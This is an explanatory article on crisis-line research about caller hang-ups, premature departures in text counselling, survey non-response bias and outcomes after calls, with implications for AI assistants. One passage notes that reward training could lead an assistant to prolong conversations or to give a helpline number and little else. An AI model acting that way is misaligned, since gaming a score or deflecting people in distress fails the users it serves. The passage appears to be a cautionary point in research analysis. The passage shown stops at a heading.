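# What crisis line research on caller hang-ups implies for the design of AI assistants

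## What is a crisis line, and what counts as a hang-up?

A crisis line is a free service, by telephone, text message or web chat, for people in acute distress. Trained volunteers or paid workers staff it, often around the clock, and many of the people who contact it are thinking about suicide. Researchers have studied these services for decades, including why callers hang up or texters stop replying, and whether that means the help was poor. The makers of AI assistants, conversational programs such as ChatGPT, now have reason to ask the same questions, because a great many people tell these programs about the same troubles. The term "hang-up" is imprecise, though, because it covers at least four different events, only two of which happen during a conversation.

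### Who runs the lines and who answers

The national crisis line in the United States is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, which replaced the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline in July 2022. Anyone can call or text 988 or open a chat on its website. The Lifeline has more than 200 independent centres, according to *Suicide Prevention* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal programmes for Congress. States, local governments and private bodies run the centres. The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), a federal health agency, oversees the network and pays for part of it. Vibrant Emotional Health, a nonprofit, administers the network and sets the training standards for counsellors.

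Other lines work differently. The Department of Veterans Affairs runs the Veterans Crisis Line itself and employs the people who answer, according to GAO's *National Crisis and Support Hotlines*. Many other centres belong to no national network. *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that only about 200 of the country's 573 hotline centres took part in 988 in 2024. The 988 figures are unusually detailed, but they cover one large network and leave out more than half of the centres.

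Counsellors are hard to find and keep. State officials told GAO that the work is stressful, the pay often uncompetitive and the hours awkward. In a 2025 survey that KFF cites, about three in four centres reported staff shortages. Shortages matter for hang-ups because how long a person waits depends largely on how many counsellors are available.

### From the queue to the goodbye

A caller to 988 first hears a menu and chooses a service, such as local help in English, help in Spanish or a transfer to the veterans' line. A chat visitor fills in a short survey that asks for their zip code and whether they are having thoughts of suicide. The system then routes each contact to a local centre, using the caller's approximate location for calls, the phone's area code for texts and the zip code for chats. If no local counsellor answers within about two minutes for a call, or five for a text or chat,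 the contact moves to a national backup centre. Backup counsellors work only in English, so someone waiting for the Spanish service stays in the queue until a counsellor answers.

Callers usually don't wait long. GAO found that the monthly average wait for calls ranged from 31 to 39 seconds between July 2022 and September 2025, while the average for texts ranged from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes.

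Once a counsellor answers, most contacts follow a loose order. The counsellor greets the person and asks what is going on. During exploration, the counsellor mostly listens, asks about what happened and checks that they have understood. In risk assessment, the counsellor asks directly about suicide and, if the answer is yes, asks how pressing the thoughts are, whether there is a plan, and what has kept the person safe so far. In planning, the two work out what the person will do next, which may mean calling a friend, seeing a local clinic or, where the danger is immediate, having the counsellor send emergency services. The last stage is closure, an ending that both sides have acknowledged. Real conversations don't keep neatly to this order, since some people disclose suicidal thoughts in their first sentence and others only when the call seems to be over.

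Conversations also vary in length. In September 2025 the average 988 call lasted about 14 minutes, the average chat 30 and the average text conversation 53, though much of the extra time in texts is silence between messages. Healthbeat's *When suicidal calls come in, who answers?* quotes Kaitlin Cooke, a Georgia woman who called the state's crisis line while contemplating suicide. She recalled that counsellors spoke to her for at least 45 minutes each time. She called from outdoors, behind her car, where her boyfriend would not hear.

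What the end of a contact could mean depends on when it happens. If a person leaves during exploration, nobody has yet asked about suicide. A person who leaves after planning may have got the help they wanted. A caller in Cooke's position might have had to hang up at any moment for reasons unrelated to the counsellor.

### Four ways for a contact to break off

The table lists the four events and how each affects the answer rate, which is the percentage of contacts that a counsellor picks up after the system sends them to a centre.

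| Event | What happens | Effect on the answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned contact | The help-seeker drops the call, text or chat before a counsellor answers | Lowers it |
| Call dropped at pick-up | The caller hangs up on hearing the counsellor's voice or first words | None: the call counts as answered |
| Premature departure | The help-seeker stops responding mid-conversation, with no goodbye and no stated wish to leave | None: the contact counts as answered |
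| Helper-ended conversation | The counsellor closes the conversation, or in effect closes it by referring the person elsewhere, before the person is ready | None: the contact counts as answered |

A line could therefore reach a 100% answer rate while every conversation on it went badly.

A high abandonment rate suggests that a crisis line has too few counsellors or a slow system. It doesn't measure how good the counsellors are, because people who abandon a contact never spoke to one. The rate is also an imperfect measure of the queue. SAMHSA, as GAO reports, lists a change of mind and random technical faults among the causes of abandonment. The 988 count starts only after a person has chosen a service, so it leaves out anyone who gives up during the recorded menu. The average wait includes only answered contacts, so people who waited too long and left don't raise it.

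A hang-up as soon as the call is answered is harder to interpret. Officials in one state told GAO that a small number of people may call hundreds of times a week, often hanging up until they reach a particular staff member they prefer. Other callers presumably lose their nerve or have misdialled. At most, a centre might learn something about its opening words from a pattern of these hang-ups. A researcher who counts them as failed conversations will overstate the number of failures, and one persistent caller can account for hundreds of them. A study of why people leave must therefore include only calls with some minimum of exchange.

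Premature departure seems much more like a judgment of the help, and sometimes it is one. The person may have felt unheard or been alarmed by a question. But a parent may have walked into the room, the battery may have died, or the person may have felt better and seen no need to say goodbye. They may also be in greater danger than before. The record is the same in all of these cases. In text conversations, it is also unclear when a silence means the person has left. Somebody has to decide how many minutes to allow, and a short limit will include people who were only slow to reply.

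A conversation ended by the helper bears most directly on the helper's conduct, because the helper chose to end it. It is also the easiest kind to miss, because the transcript may look orderly, with a courteous farewell and a phone number for a clinic. Not every such ending is a mistake. A counsellor may have to stop an abusive call, and a person in immediate danger may need an ambulance more than further talk. An ending is premature if the person was not ready for it. To find that out, someone has to read or listen to the conversation, or ask the person, because timestamps and call counts don't show it.

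### How many contacts, and how many answers

GAO compiled the monthly volumes for 988 from its first month to September 2025.

| Method | July 2022 | September 2025 | Change | Answer rate over the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 245,905 | 460,264 | +87% | Rose from about 83% to about 90% |
| Texts | 33,279 | 119,747 | +260% | Moved between about 82% and 100% |
| Chats | 75,441 | 92,936 | +23% | Moved between about 70% and 99% |
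| All | 354,625 | 672,947 | +90% | |

Volume has continued to grow since. According to KFF, the total since launch had reached 23.3 million contacts by March 2026, and monthly volume from late 2025 was often close to or above 700,000. These are contacts, not people, so someone who calls ten times is counted ten times.

The call answer rate improved even though the network received many more calls, but the number of unanswered calls did not fall. About 42,000 calls (17%) went unanswered in July 2022, compared with about 46,000 (10%) in September 2025. The rate also varied widely by state, from about 57% to 100% in September 2025.

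The longer a counsellor spends with one person, the longer others wait, so a crisis line always has a reason to end a conversation regardless of how the person in it is doing. Answer rates for texts and chats fell in June and July 2024, when advertising and system improvements brought a surge of contacts. They fell again from June to September 2025, which SAMHSA officials attributed partly to longer conversations. Some counsellors handle several text conversations at once, which shortens the queue but presumably gives each person less attention.

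### Georgia changes its definition

Georgia pays Carelon Behavioral Health to run its crisis lines. In 2025 Carelon dropped the subcontractor that had managed staffing, and performance fell sharply from March, Healthbeat reported. The state requires an abandonment rate of 3% or less, but its behavioural health commissioner, Kevin Tanner, wrote to Carelon that the rate was 18%.

After that letter, the state narrowed its definition of an abandoned call, and the reported rate went down. The state now counts a call as abandoned only if the caller disconnects after more than 30 seconds on hold, and it leaves out calls that move to a backup centre.

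Each change is defensible on its own. Someone who hangs up after five seconds may have dialled by accident, and a call that moves to a backup centre may well reach a counsellor there. But 30 seconds is a generous cutoff for a service where the average answered call waits about that long. The new count omits a frightened person who gives up after 25 seconds, even though they reached no one. The timing is also awkward, because the state changed the count when the contractor's rate was six times the limit, and the rates before and after can no longer be compared.

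The collapse and much of the recovery were real, since both also show up in a measure that the state did not redefine, the share of its 988 calls answered by counsellors inside Georgia. That share had been more than 80%. It dropped to 73% in March and 62% in April, then recovered to 72% in October and 79% in December.

In more recent data, different definitions give different rates for the same calls. In June 2026 the network routed 12,651 calls to Georgia, according to 988 Lifeline's *In-State KPI Report June 2026* (2026). Counsellors in the state answered 11,055 of them, or 87%. Callers abandoned 1,120, about 9%, and the remaining 476 went to national backup. By the network's definition, abandonment was still about three times Georgia's limit. If the measure is whether callers reach a counsellor with local knowledge, the 476 also count as failures, and the rate is nearly 13%. Georgia's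 own rule excludes callers who give up within half a minute, so its rate would be below 9% if any of the 1,120 did so, but the published totals do not list them separately.

### Why the comparison with AI assistants arises

Figures for ChatGPT need the same caution. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people a week, based on the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive announced the same month, as reported in ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026) still used the October 2025 data for its estimate of more than a million. OpenAI warned that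 such conversations are rare enough for small changes in method to change the result, and that its detection system wrongly flags some conversations. The estimate covers weekly users worldwide, while 988 counts contacts in one country, many of them from people who are not suicidal, so comparing the two shows little more than that both are very large.

An assistant such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that developers first train to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. They then train it to behave well in conversation, in part through reinforcement learning, in which human raters or an automatic grader score the model's replies and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. If longer conversations score higher, the model will tend to prolong them, and if the safest-looking reply scores highest, it may learn to give out a helpline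 number and say little else. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that ChatGPT refers people who express suicidal intent to 988 in the United States and to Samaritans in Britain. But not everyone who talks to an assistant will talk to a person. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who, before her death, confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but kept them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. An assistant normally replies within seconds, so its users are unlikely to give up while waiting in a queue. They can still stop replying partway through a conversation, though, and the assistant can still refer them elsewhere too soon. Crisis lines have dealt with both problems for much longer than software companies have.

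## How often do people leave mid-conversation, and what does it mean?

People often leave text counselling mid-conversation. Some of the best records come from Open Up, a free 24-hour service in Hong Kong where people aged 11 to 35 can message a social worker or trained volunteer through a website or an app such as WhatsApp. By one count, users left more than four in ten of its conversations prematurely. The meaning of these departures is much less certain, because people who leave seldom answer surveys and nobody sees what they do next.

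### Counting departures

Xu, Chan and colleagues (2021) counted premature departures in *Detecting premature departure in online text-based counseling using logic-based pattern matching*. Their definition is essentially the one already given, and it depends on what the person wrote, not on whether the conversation was finished. Someone who got all the help they wanted and then closed the window without a word counts as having departed prematurely, while someone who typed "my mum's home, I have to go" halfway through does not.

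The researchers automated the classification of sessions to avoid reading tens of thousands of transcripts. Human coders labelled 575 sessions as departures or completed sessions. The researchers then used 80% of these to develop rules that a program could match against a transcript, and kept the other 20%, about 115 sessions, for a test. They scored the program by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged sessions that the coders had labelled departures) and recall (the share of the coders' departures that the program flagged). F1 was 97% on the training sessions and 92% on the test sessions.

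The 92% score better indicates how the rules perform on new transcripts. If about 50 of the 115 test sessions were departures, that score would mean roughly four missed departures and four false alarms. These errors mostly cancel out in the total, so the overall departure rate should be fairly reliable even where individual labels are wrong. But the score only measures agreement about how a conversation ended, not why.

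Across the full set of 34,821 sessions, the program classified 15,150 (43.5%) as premature departures and 19,671 (56.5%) as completed.

Later studies of the same service, using the same rules, give different rates. In *Tracking and Profiling Repeated Users Over Time in Text-Based Counseling*, Xu, Chan and colleagues (2024) studied the first conversations of 26,910 people who first contacted the service between 2018 and 2021, and their figures work out at 46%. In *Assessing Heterogeneity in Sentiment Changes in Text-Based Counseling*, Fu, Hsu and colleagues (2025) found a rate of 28.6% among 6,207 first conversations from late 2021 to mid-2024. Part of the gap is probably due to selection, because Fu and colleagues included only people who had filled in an eight-question survey before the conversation, and people willing to do that are presumably more likely to stay. The service or its users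 may also have changed between the two periods.

Rates from other services are even harder to compare. *Reaching Young People Through Texting-Based Crisis Counseling* (Nesmith, 2018) cites a 2013 pilot study of an American text line in which 26% of texters ended the session without resolution, mostly by no longer replying. *Hanging in the Balance* (Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2025), which studies the American service Crisis Text Line, uses the counsellor's last message to infer that a texter has left, for instance when the counsellor remarks that the texter hasn't replied in a while. Two methods of detecting departures could easily give different rates for the same conversations.

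### Conversations too short to count

All these percentages also depend on which sessions researchers count as conversations. Open Up calls a session valid only if it contains at least four message exchanges between the help-seeker and the counsellor. Fu and colleagues excluded 149,739 of 222,005 sessions (67.4%) because they had fewer. Counting all of those as departures would put the rate above two-thirds, even if nobody else had left early.

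That would be far too high as an estimate of failed conversations. The service uses the threshold because some people log on without showing any intention of using the service, and a sentiment analysis can do little with two or three messages. Others may have given up in the queue, since people in the final sample waited 13 minutes on average for a counsellor. But the threshold also removes frightened people who write "hi", read the counsellor's greeting and lose their nerve, because they leave the same record as people who were only curious. Crisis Text Line's *United in Empathy 2022* (2023) similarly leaves out conversations where the texter dropped off after making contact.

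The exclusion is reasonable for a study of how conversations unfold, but it means that 28.6% and 43.5% are rates among people who had already got through the opening. We can't tell from them how many people leave because of a clumsy opening.

### Who answers the survey

One way to learn what a departure means is to ask the person. Open Up invites people to rate the session afterwards. Yip, Chan and colleagues (2021) report in *The Opportunities and Challenges of the First Three Years of Open Up* that 81.5% of respondents found the service helpful, but the response rate was 17.4%.

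A low response rate is a problem only if the people who answer differ from those who don't. In the 2021 study of Open Up, 15.2% of people who completed their session filled in the survey, compared with 4.0% of those who left early. The table shows how this difference could affect the survey's results, using real session counts and response rates and two helpfulness figures assumed for illustration.

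| | Left early | Completed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 15,150 | 19,671 | 34,821 |
| Share of sessions | 43.5% | 56.5% | 100% |
| Response rate | 4.0% | 15.2% | 10.3% |
| Answers (approximate) | 606 | 2,990 | 3,596 |
| Share of answers | 17% | 83% | 100% |
| Found it helpful (assumed) | 60% | 90% | |
| Helpful, from the raw survey | | | 85% |
| Helpful, after reweighting | | | 77% |

People who left early account for 43.5% of sessions but only about 17% of answers, so the raw average mostly reflects those who stayed. Reweighting counts each group by its share of sessions, so each answer from an early leaver represents 25 sessions and each answer from a completer represents between six and seven. The reweighted average is 0.435 × 60% + 0.565 × 90% = 77%, eight points below the raw figure.

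With these response rates, the raw survey overstates helpfulness by about 0.27 times the gap between the two groups. A 30-point gap would lower the 81.5% published by Yip and colleagues to between 73% and 74%, and a 10-point gap would lower it to about 79%. These corrections are rough because that survey had a higher overall response rate. A service that knows which of its sessions ended early can calculate the correction properly with little effort.

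Reweighting still assumes that the 4% of early leavers who answered the survey are representative of the 96% who didn't. Those who answered may well be unusual, since they came back to rate a conversation they had left. Suppose the completers' figure of 90% is right and that 60% of the early leavers who answered were helped. The overall figure could then be anywhere from 52%, if none of the early leavers who didn't answer were helped, to 94%, if all of them were. The survey alone can't narrow that range, and the completers' 90% is also uncertain because about 85% of them didn't answer either.

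Survey completion rates are low at other services too. Xu and colleagues (2024) cite rates of 23% at Crisis Text Line and 9% at a web chat service for young people, along with earlier findings that people who complete such surveys tend to be more satisfied. In *Listening to Shout user feedback at scale*, Piwek warns of the same bias in feedback about Shout, a British text line on which 84% of the people who left written comments had found the conversation helpful.

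Researchers can get around survey non-response by grading transcripts, which exist for every conversation. In *Adapting from Downturns* (2026), a study of how crisis counsellors develop their skills, a grader reads the end of each conversation and scores it from 1 to 5. The score is high if the texter seems supported and reaches some closure, and low if the texter disengages or doesn't improve. Because the scale counts disengagement as a poor outcome, a person who felt better and stopped texting would probably get a low score. The scores therefore can't be used to find out whether leaving is a bad outcome.

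In the Open Up survey, people who left early rated the session as less helpful, and less effective at reducing their distress, than people who completed it. This may be because unhappy people leave, or because people who leave partway through get less help and rate it accordingly. The finding is based on roughly 600 of the 15,150 people who left. It is decent evidence that leaving early and having a poor experience go together, but weak evidence about what a typical departure means.

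### Three paths through a conversation

Fu and colleagues analyzed what help-seekers wrote instead of relying on the post-session survey. They used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to label each help-seeker message as positive (+1), neutral (0) or negative (−1). They divided each session into five parts with equal numbers of messages and averaged the scores in each part. Then they fitted a growth mixture model, which finds a small number of typical curves and assigns each session to the one it most resembles. They tried one to six curves, and three fitted best.

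In the largest group, 63.1% of sessions, messages grew more negative early on, stayed at that level through the middle and recovered towards the end. Another 18.9% improved steadily after a flat start. In the remaining 18.0%, which the researchers call the deterioration class, messages grew more negative until the middle of the session and then stayed at that level.

Early leavers were heavily concentrated in the deterioration class. Their odds of being in that class rather than the dip-then-rebound class were 9.76 times those of people who stayed, after adjusting for factors such as age, distress and the main problem. If 20% of the dip-then-rebound class left early, that odds ratio would put the share in the deterioration class at about 71%, which is about 3.5 times as high, not ten times. These shares are hypothetical but compatible with the 28.6% who left early overall.

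People may leave because the conversation is making them feel worse. Fu and colleagues lean towards this explanation, suggesting that the class might reflect a mismatch between what people needed and what they got. They propose that software could detect the pattern and prompt a counsellor to bring in a more experienced colleague.

### Could leaving produce the pattern?

A problem with that reading is that scores fall before they rise in most conversations, so a person who leaves near the low point leaves before the scores recover. The method makes this worse because it divides every session into fifths regardless of length. If someone leaves after 30 messages of what would have been a 50-message conversation, the method spreads those 30 messages across the whole scale, with no indication that the end is missing.

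Fu and colleagues publish sample scores for one session from each class, so the effect is easy to check. The middle row below shows their dip-then-rebound example cut off three-fifths of the way through, with the part before the cut divided into fifths again. This assumes that messages came at an even rate and that the mood was constant within each original fifth.

| Part of the session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
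|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dip-then-rebound example, complete | −0.75 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.40 | +0.60 |
| The same session, cut off after three-fifths | −0.75 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Deterioration example | −0.67 | −0.71 | −0.83 | −0.86 | −0.86 |

The shortened session falls until the middle and then levels off, the pattern Fu and colleagues describe for the deterioration class. The help-seeker and counsellor are the same in the first two rows, which differ only in that the help-seeker left in one of them.

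Goodbyes add to the distortion. The labelling scheme counts gratitude as positive, and people tend to say thank you at the end. The average help-seeker sent about 24 messages, or roughly five in each fifth of the session, and only about two of the 24 were positive. If the last five messages were all negative, that fifth would score −1.00. If two of them were thanks instead, it would score −0.20, even if the person felt no better. Someone who leaves without a word never sends those thanks, so premature departure lowers the final score almost by definition.

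A low point in the middle needn't mean anything has gone wrong, either. *Using hidden Markov modelling to reveal in-session stages in text-based counselling* (Fu, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) found that Open Up sessions typically move from identifying and exploring the problem to working on solutions. People describing their troubles in detail will write negative sentences. In Crisis Text Line conversations about grief, *Empath* (2026) found that distress rose slightly on average after counsellors asked questions or restated what the person had said, and interpreted this as part of drawing the person out.

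Still, the cut-off effect probably doesn't explain the whole class. If the illustration above is roughly right, more than a quarter of the deterioration class stayed to the end, so a missing ending can't explain their low scores. In the published example, which seems to be one of these cases, the counsellor suggested several sources of help and the person remained hopeless. People in the class were also more likely to report, before the session began, that they had suicidal thoughts (odds ratio 1.28) or had come about family problems (1.56), and leaving early can't have caused those earlier answers.

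A fairer test would compare people at the same point in the conversation. For example, a researcher could take every session that reached the help-seeker's tenth message, score only those ten messages, and see who left later. If people whose messages were already getting darker left more often, that would be evidence that decline comes before leaving. The odds ratio of 9.76 isn't evidence of this, because it compares finished conversations with unfinished ones. A counsellor also couldn't use the fifths during a live session, because nobody knows where the fourth fifth begins until the conversation is over. Fu and colleagues suggest that a practical tool should track messages one by one.

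### Why people leave

The possible reasons for leaving range from good news to an emergency. Each might leave some trace.

| Reason | What might point to it |
|---|---|
| Relief | Calmer or thankful last messages, a plan already made |
| Interruption | Silence after an ordinary message, then a return within hours |
| Lost privacy | Suddenly short or guarded replies, then a return later |
| Flat battery or lost signal | A dropped connection, with no sign that the person closed the window |
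| Dissatisfaction | Complaints, or one-word answers to the counsellor's questions |
| Rising risk | Messages that suggest growing danger before the silence |

Several of these clues overlap, a person can have more than one reason for leaving, and services rarely get to ask. *Counselling in humanitarian settings*, an analysis of 18 programmes, reports that of 5,683 clients who dropped out, 83.6% gave no reason or couldn't be traced, 11.8% said they felt better and 0.2% said they were dissatisfied. Among people with a known reason, about seven in ten left because they felt better. That proportion shouldn't be applied to everyone else, because it is easier to tell a counsellor that you feel better than that the sessions were useless, so the unhappy clients probably left without giving a reason.

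Studies of longer treatment give mixed evidence on whether people leave because they feel better. *Young People Who Meaningfully Improve Are More Likely to Mutually Agree* reports that improvement tends to go with an agreed ending, which suggests that relief isn't usually why people leave without a word. But *Novel Telehealth Adaptations for Evidence-Based Outpatient Suicide Treatment* reports that 22 patients who left a suicide treatment programme early had improved on average, with their score for how often they had suicidal thoughts falling from 1.82 to 0.91 on a scale that runs to 3. That group was tiny and had no comparison group, and people often enter treatment at their worst, so some improvement was likely anyway. Both studies also concern treatment lasting weeks, and leaving a single chat is a much smaller decision.

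The most useful evidence about Open Up itself comes from data on who returned. In the 2024 study by Xu and colleagues, 51.6% of people who later came back had left their first conversation early, compared with 43.4% of people who didn't come back within a year. Put another way, about 38% of early leavers returned, compared with 31% of people who completed the session. If the service had put off most early leavers, we would expect them to return less often than people who completed the session.

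Interruption would explain this quite well. Nearly two-thirds of the returning users belonged to a group the researchers call episodic, who made a few contacts close together. At least a quarter of that group made all their contacts within a day, and 54% of the group had left the first conversation early, so some of them may have been resuming a conversation they hadn't finished. But greater need could also explain both the leaving and the returning, because returning users had somewhat higher suicide risk at first contact (8.0% were rated high or crisis level, compared with 6.1% of one-time users). Open Up also matched users imperfectly. It recognised website visitors by IP address, so someone who left a conversation at home and returned from school would be counted as two people.

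Text conversations are long, which leaves plenty of time for interruptions. Nesmith reports that a text session needed about an hour to cover what a phone call covers in ten minutes, and the sessions Fu and colleagues studied averaged 63 minutes. Yip and colleagues note that young people often choose text so that nobody can overhear them. Someone looking over their shoulder can still read the conversation, though. None of these studies measured how many conversations end because the user was interrupted or lost privacy.

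Complaints to Shout show that a texter who pauses can be mistaken for one who has left. Piwek analysed close to 40,000 written comments from 2024 and 2025. Among comments on conversations rated unhelpful, 12% were about time limits or about finding the conversation closed after stepping away briefly. Those texters hadn't meant to leave. They were perhaps one in fifty of everyone who commented, but people who stepped away and never looked at the phone again wouldn't have known to complain.

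Some people are also dissatisfied with the conversation. A tenth of the negative comments to Shout described it as robotic or impersonal. Among the young adults with suicidal thoughts interviewed for *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, bad experiences were usually linked to replies that felt robotic or poorly tailored to the person. These sources show what people dislike, but not how often it makes them leave. People can also stay to the end out of politeness, even when they find the conversation useless.

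Some people may leave because staff are dividing their attention between conversations. GAO's *Veterans Crisis Line* (2025) reports that handling several chats and texts at once makes it harder for the line's staff to focus. Task & Purpose, a military news site, reports that GAO linked the practice to more frequent "abandonments". The site doesn't specify whether those veterans left before or after a counsellor answered, and only those who left after an answer would count as premature departures.

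Of the reasons people might leave, rising risk matters most and has the least direct evidence. Xu and colleagues suggested in 2021 that a departure might indicate it. Fu and colleagues found a modest link between suicidal thoughts and deterioration, but it concerns how people felt before the session, not whether they were in more danger when they stopped replying. Because the service is anonymous, counsellors often can't check on someone who has gone quiet. However, Open Up's software continuously estimates suicide risk from the messages, and counsellors can correct the estimate. Comparing the last rating before each silence with ratings at the same point in completed conversations would show whether people tend to leave as their risk is rising, without relying on survey responses.

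## Do people end up better off, and does a longer conversation help?

Researchers can't tell from the way a conversation ended whether it helped, so they have also asked people how they felt, at the end of the contact and weeks later. Most of those who answer feel better and give the conversation some of the credit. But the main studies have no comparison group, and those who answer are a small, selected group, so nobody knows how large the benefit is. The evidence on length is even weaker. Some studies link longer conversations to better results, and others link them to worse results.

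### During the call and in the weeks after

Two linked American studies from 2007 followed people who called eight crisis centres between March 2003 and July 2004. Both measured changes in distress or suicidal intent during the call or by its end (proximal outcomes), and both contacted callers again within about three weeks.

*An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (Gould, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers and found that their suicidality fell significantly from the start to the end of the call. The 380 callers (35%) who took part in the follow-up felt less hopelessness and psychological pain than at the end of the call. Their intent to die had not fallen further, according to *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2025), which recounts the 2007 results. Of the callers followed up, 43.2%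 had had suicidal thoughts again.

A caller's intent to die at the end of the call predicted later suicidal thoughts, plans or attempts better than anything else the researchers measured. That is some reason to take end-of-call ratings seriously, since ratings given purely out of politeness wouldn't predict anything. It also suggests that callers whose intent is still high should be called back first. But it doesn't prove that lowering someone's intent during a call makes them safer three weeks later. People with less severe troubles might finish the call with lower intent and do better afterwards, whatever the counsellor did.

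The companion study, *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1* (Kalafat, Gould and colleagues, 2007), covered 1,617 callers whom staff had classed as non-suicidal. Their distress also fell during the call and kept falling afterwards. Of the 801 who took part in the follow-up, nearly 12% (about 95 people) said they had had suicidal thoughts during the call or since. Some presumably had those thoughts during the call and didn't mention them, perhaps because nobody asked, while others may have developed them later. The figure combines the two groups, so it isn't a rate of missed cases, but it is a good reason not to assume that someone is safe because suicide didn't come up. Only about a third of the callers who received a mental health referral had acted on it by the follow-up.

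### What 437 callers said about their calls

For the 2025 study, interviewers telephoned 437 adults an average of 13 days after they had called the Lifeline while suicidal. Of these callers, 97.7% said the call had helped (71.7% a lot and 26.0% a little). Three people said it had made things a little worse.

The interviewers also asked callers how much the call had stopped them from killing themselves, and 88.1% answered "a lot" or "a little". Most of the rest, 44 people, said the question didn't apply because they hadn't been at risk of acting on their thoughts. Excluding those 44, the figure would be 98%.

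This is not a count of lives saved. In the same interviews, 111 callers said that at the time of the call they had been not at all likely to act on their thoughts. Even if they included all 44 people who called the question irrelevant, all seven who answered "not at all" and the three who gave no answer, at least 57 of them still said the call had stopped them from acting. They may have meant that the call kept matters from getting that far, or they may just have been grateful.

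Suicidal thoughts were still common after the call. Of the callers who answered the question about them, 40.8% had had such thoughts since the call, close to the 43.2% in the earlier study. The share was 27.9% among those who had been not at all likely to act and 51.6% among those who had been extremely likely. It was also higher among people in treatment with a mental health professional (50.3%, against 32.6% of the others), probably because people in treatment are more likely to be seriously unwell in the first place, not because treatment causes suicidal thoughts. Similar differences between callers can distort any comparison between kinds of calls, including long and short ones.

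A call can therefore help a great deal without ending the caller's suicidal thoughts, so a service that measured only one of these outcomes would be misled.

These callers were also a favourable sample. Counsellors asked 1,169 suicidal callers for permission to pass on their details, and 900 agreed. The researchers selected 642 of them, found 22 ineligible and interviewed about 70% of the rest. But counsellors were told to ask only at the end of a call, once they had finished helping, and not to ask anyone who needed emergency services. The 97.7% therefore excludes anyone who hung up partway through, and it probably leaves out most of the calls that went badly.

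Ratings at other American services are lower. Gould and colleagues cite figures of about 90% for Crisis Text Line, 82% for the Veterans Crisis Line and 66.8% for the Lifeline's own chat service. They suggest that the services may reach different people, and that ratings may depend on whether people answer an interviewer or an automated survey. People probably find it easier to tell a web form than a friendly interviewer that the help was no good. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Veterans Crisis Line figure came from interviews and the higher Crisis Text Line figure came from an automated survey.

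### A week or two later

Samaritans, a charity whose volunteers answer calls across Britain and Ireland, commissioned a study of its telephone helpline in which callers rated their distress out of ten at the start and end of the call and again a week later. On average, distress was significantly lower at both later points than at the start. Seven in ten callers said after a week that they felt better and that the call had contributed.

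A result like this leaves out anyone who doesn't answer the follow-up a week later, which could bias it in either direction. People may not answer because they feel fine and want to forget the whole thing, or because they are doing badly.

Sometimes the same people answer twice, which removes part of the problem. *Texting for help* (Sindahl, 2019), a doctoral thesis on the text service of the Danish child helpline BørneTelefonen, reports on 603 sessions after which the child filled in one questionnaire right away and another two weeks later. Right after the session, 84.9% gave a positive rating overall. Two weeks later, 62.9% did, and the share of negative ratings had risen from 13.3% to 28.9%. The fall can't be due to a change in who answered. Some of the benefit seems to have worn off, or the first ratings partly reflected how good it felt to have just talked to someone kind.

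### What would have happened without the call

People tend to contact a crisis line when they feel at their worst, and many of them would feel better a few weeks later even if nobody had answered. A friend may have visited, or the argument that set off the crisis may have blown over. This makes it hard to tell whether the call caused any improvement seen after two or three weeks. Natural recovery is less likely to explain a drop in distress within a single call, because moods that bad don't usually lift by themselves in a quarter of an hour. The bigger concern with those results is that callers will overstate how much better they feel out of kindness to the person who has just spent time on them.

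The usual solution is to randomly assign people to get help or not, but no service could leave suicidal callers unanswered to create a comparison group. *Conducting research in crisis helpline settings* describes the evidence for helplines as varied and attributes this to ethical and methodological difficulties of this kind. A service could still randomly assign callers to one of two acceptable kinds of help, such as a check-in call the next day or three days later. That would show which works better, but not how much better either is than no help.

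Interviews also can't include people who died after a call. The studies make it fairly likely that most callers who complete a call feel better at the end of it, but they don't show how many deaths crisis lines prevent.

### Five kinds of caller

Call logs cover nearly everyone who calls, including people who would never answer a survey, but they don't record how callers felt.

Grigorash, O'Neill and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Caller Type From a Mental Health and Well-Being Helpline*, analysed almost four years of calls to Samaritans Ireland. They linked 1.387 million answered calls to 53,629 anonymous caller IDs, then used a clustering program to group the callers by how often they called, how long they talked on average and how much the length varied. Five groups gave the clearest result. The last two columns of the table below come from multiplying the group averages, so they are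 rough, especially the shares of talk time.

| Group | Callers | Calls per caller | Average call | Share of calls | Share of talk time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 35,218 | 5 | 5 min | 12% | 6% |
| Standard prolific | 7,895 | 89 | 16 min | 50% | 70% |
| One-off | 7,749 | 1 | 36 min | 1% | 2% |
| Unpredictable | 2,727 | 25 | 31 min | 5% | 13% |
| Elite prolific | 40 | 11,042 | 3 min | 32% | 9% |

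The 40 "elite prolific" callers each rang about eight times a day, year after year. Grigorash and colleagues put their share at 20% of all calls, presumably using a larger total than the linked calls in the table. Either way, they took up much less of the volunteers' time than the number of calls suggests. Volunteers spent most of their talking time with the nearly 8,000 people who each called dozens of times and spoke for about 15 minutes per call.

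An average call length for the whole helpline would describe almost none of these people, and it wouldn't show who was getting help. The one-off callers had the longest conversations and hardly ever came back. One good talk may have been enough for them, or they may have talked for half an hour without being helped and given up on the service. A typical caller's five minutes could likewise be brief reassurance or a conversation that never developed.

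### The same service, longer calls

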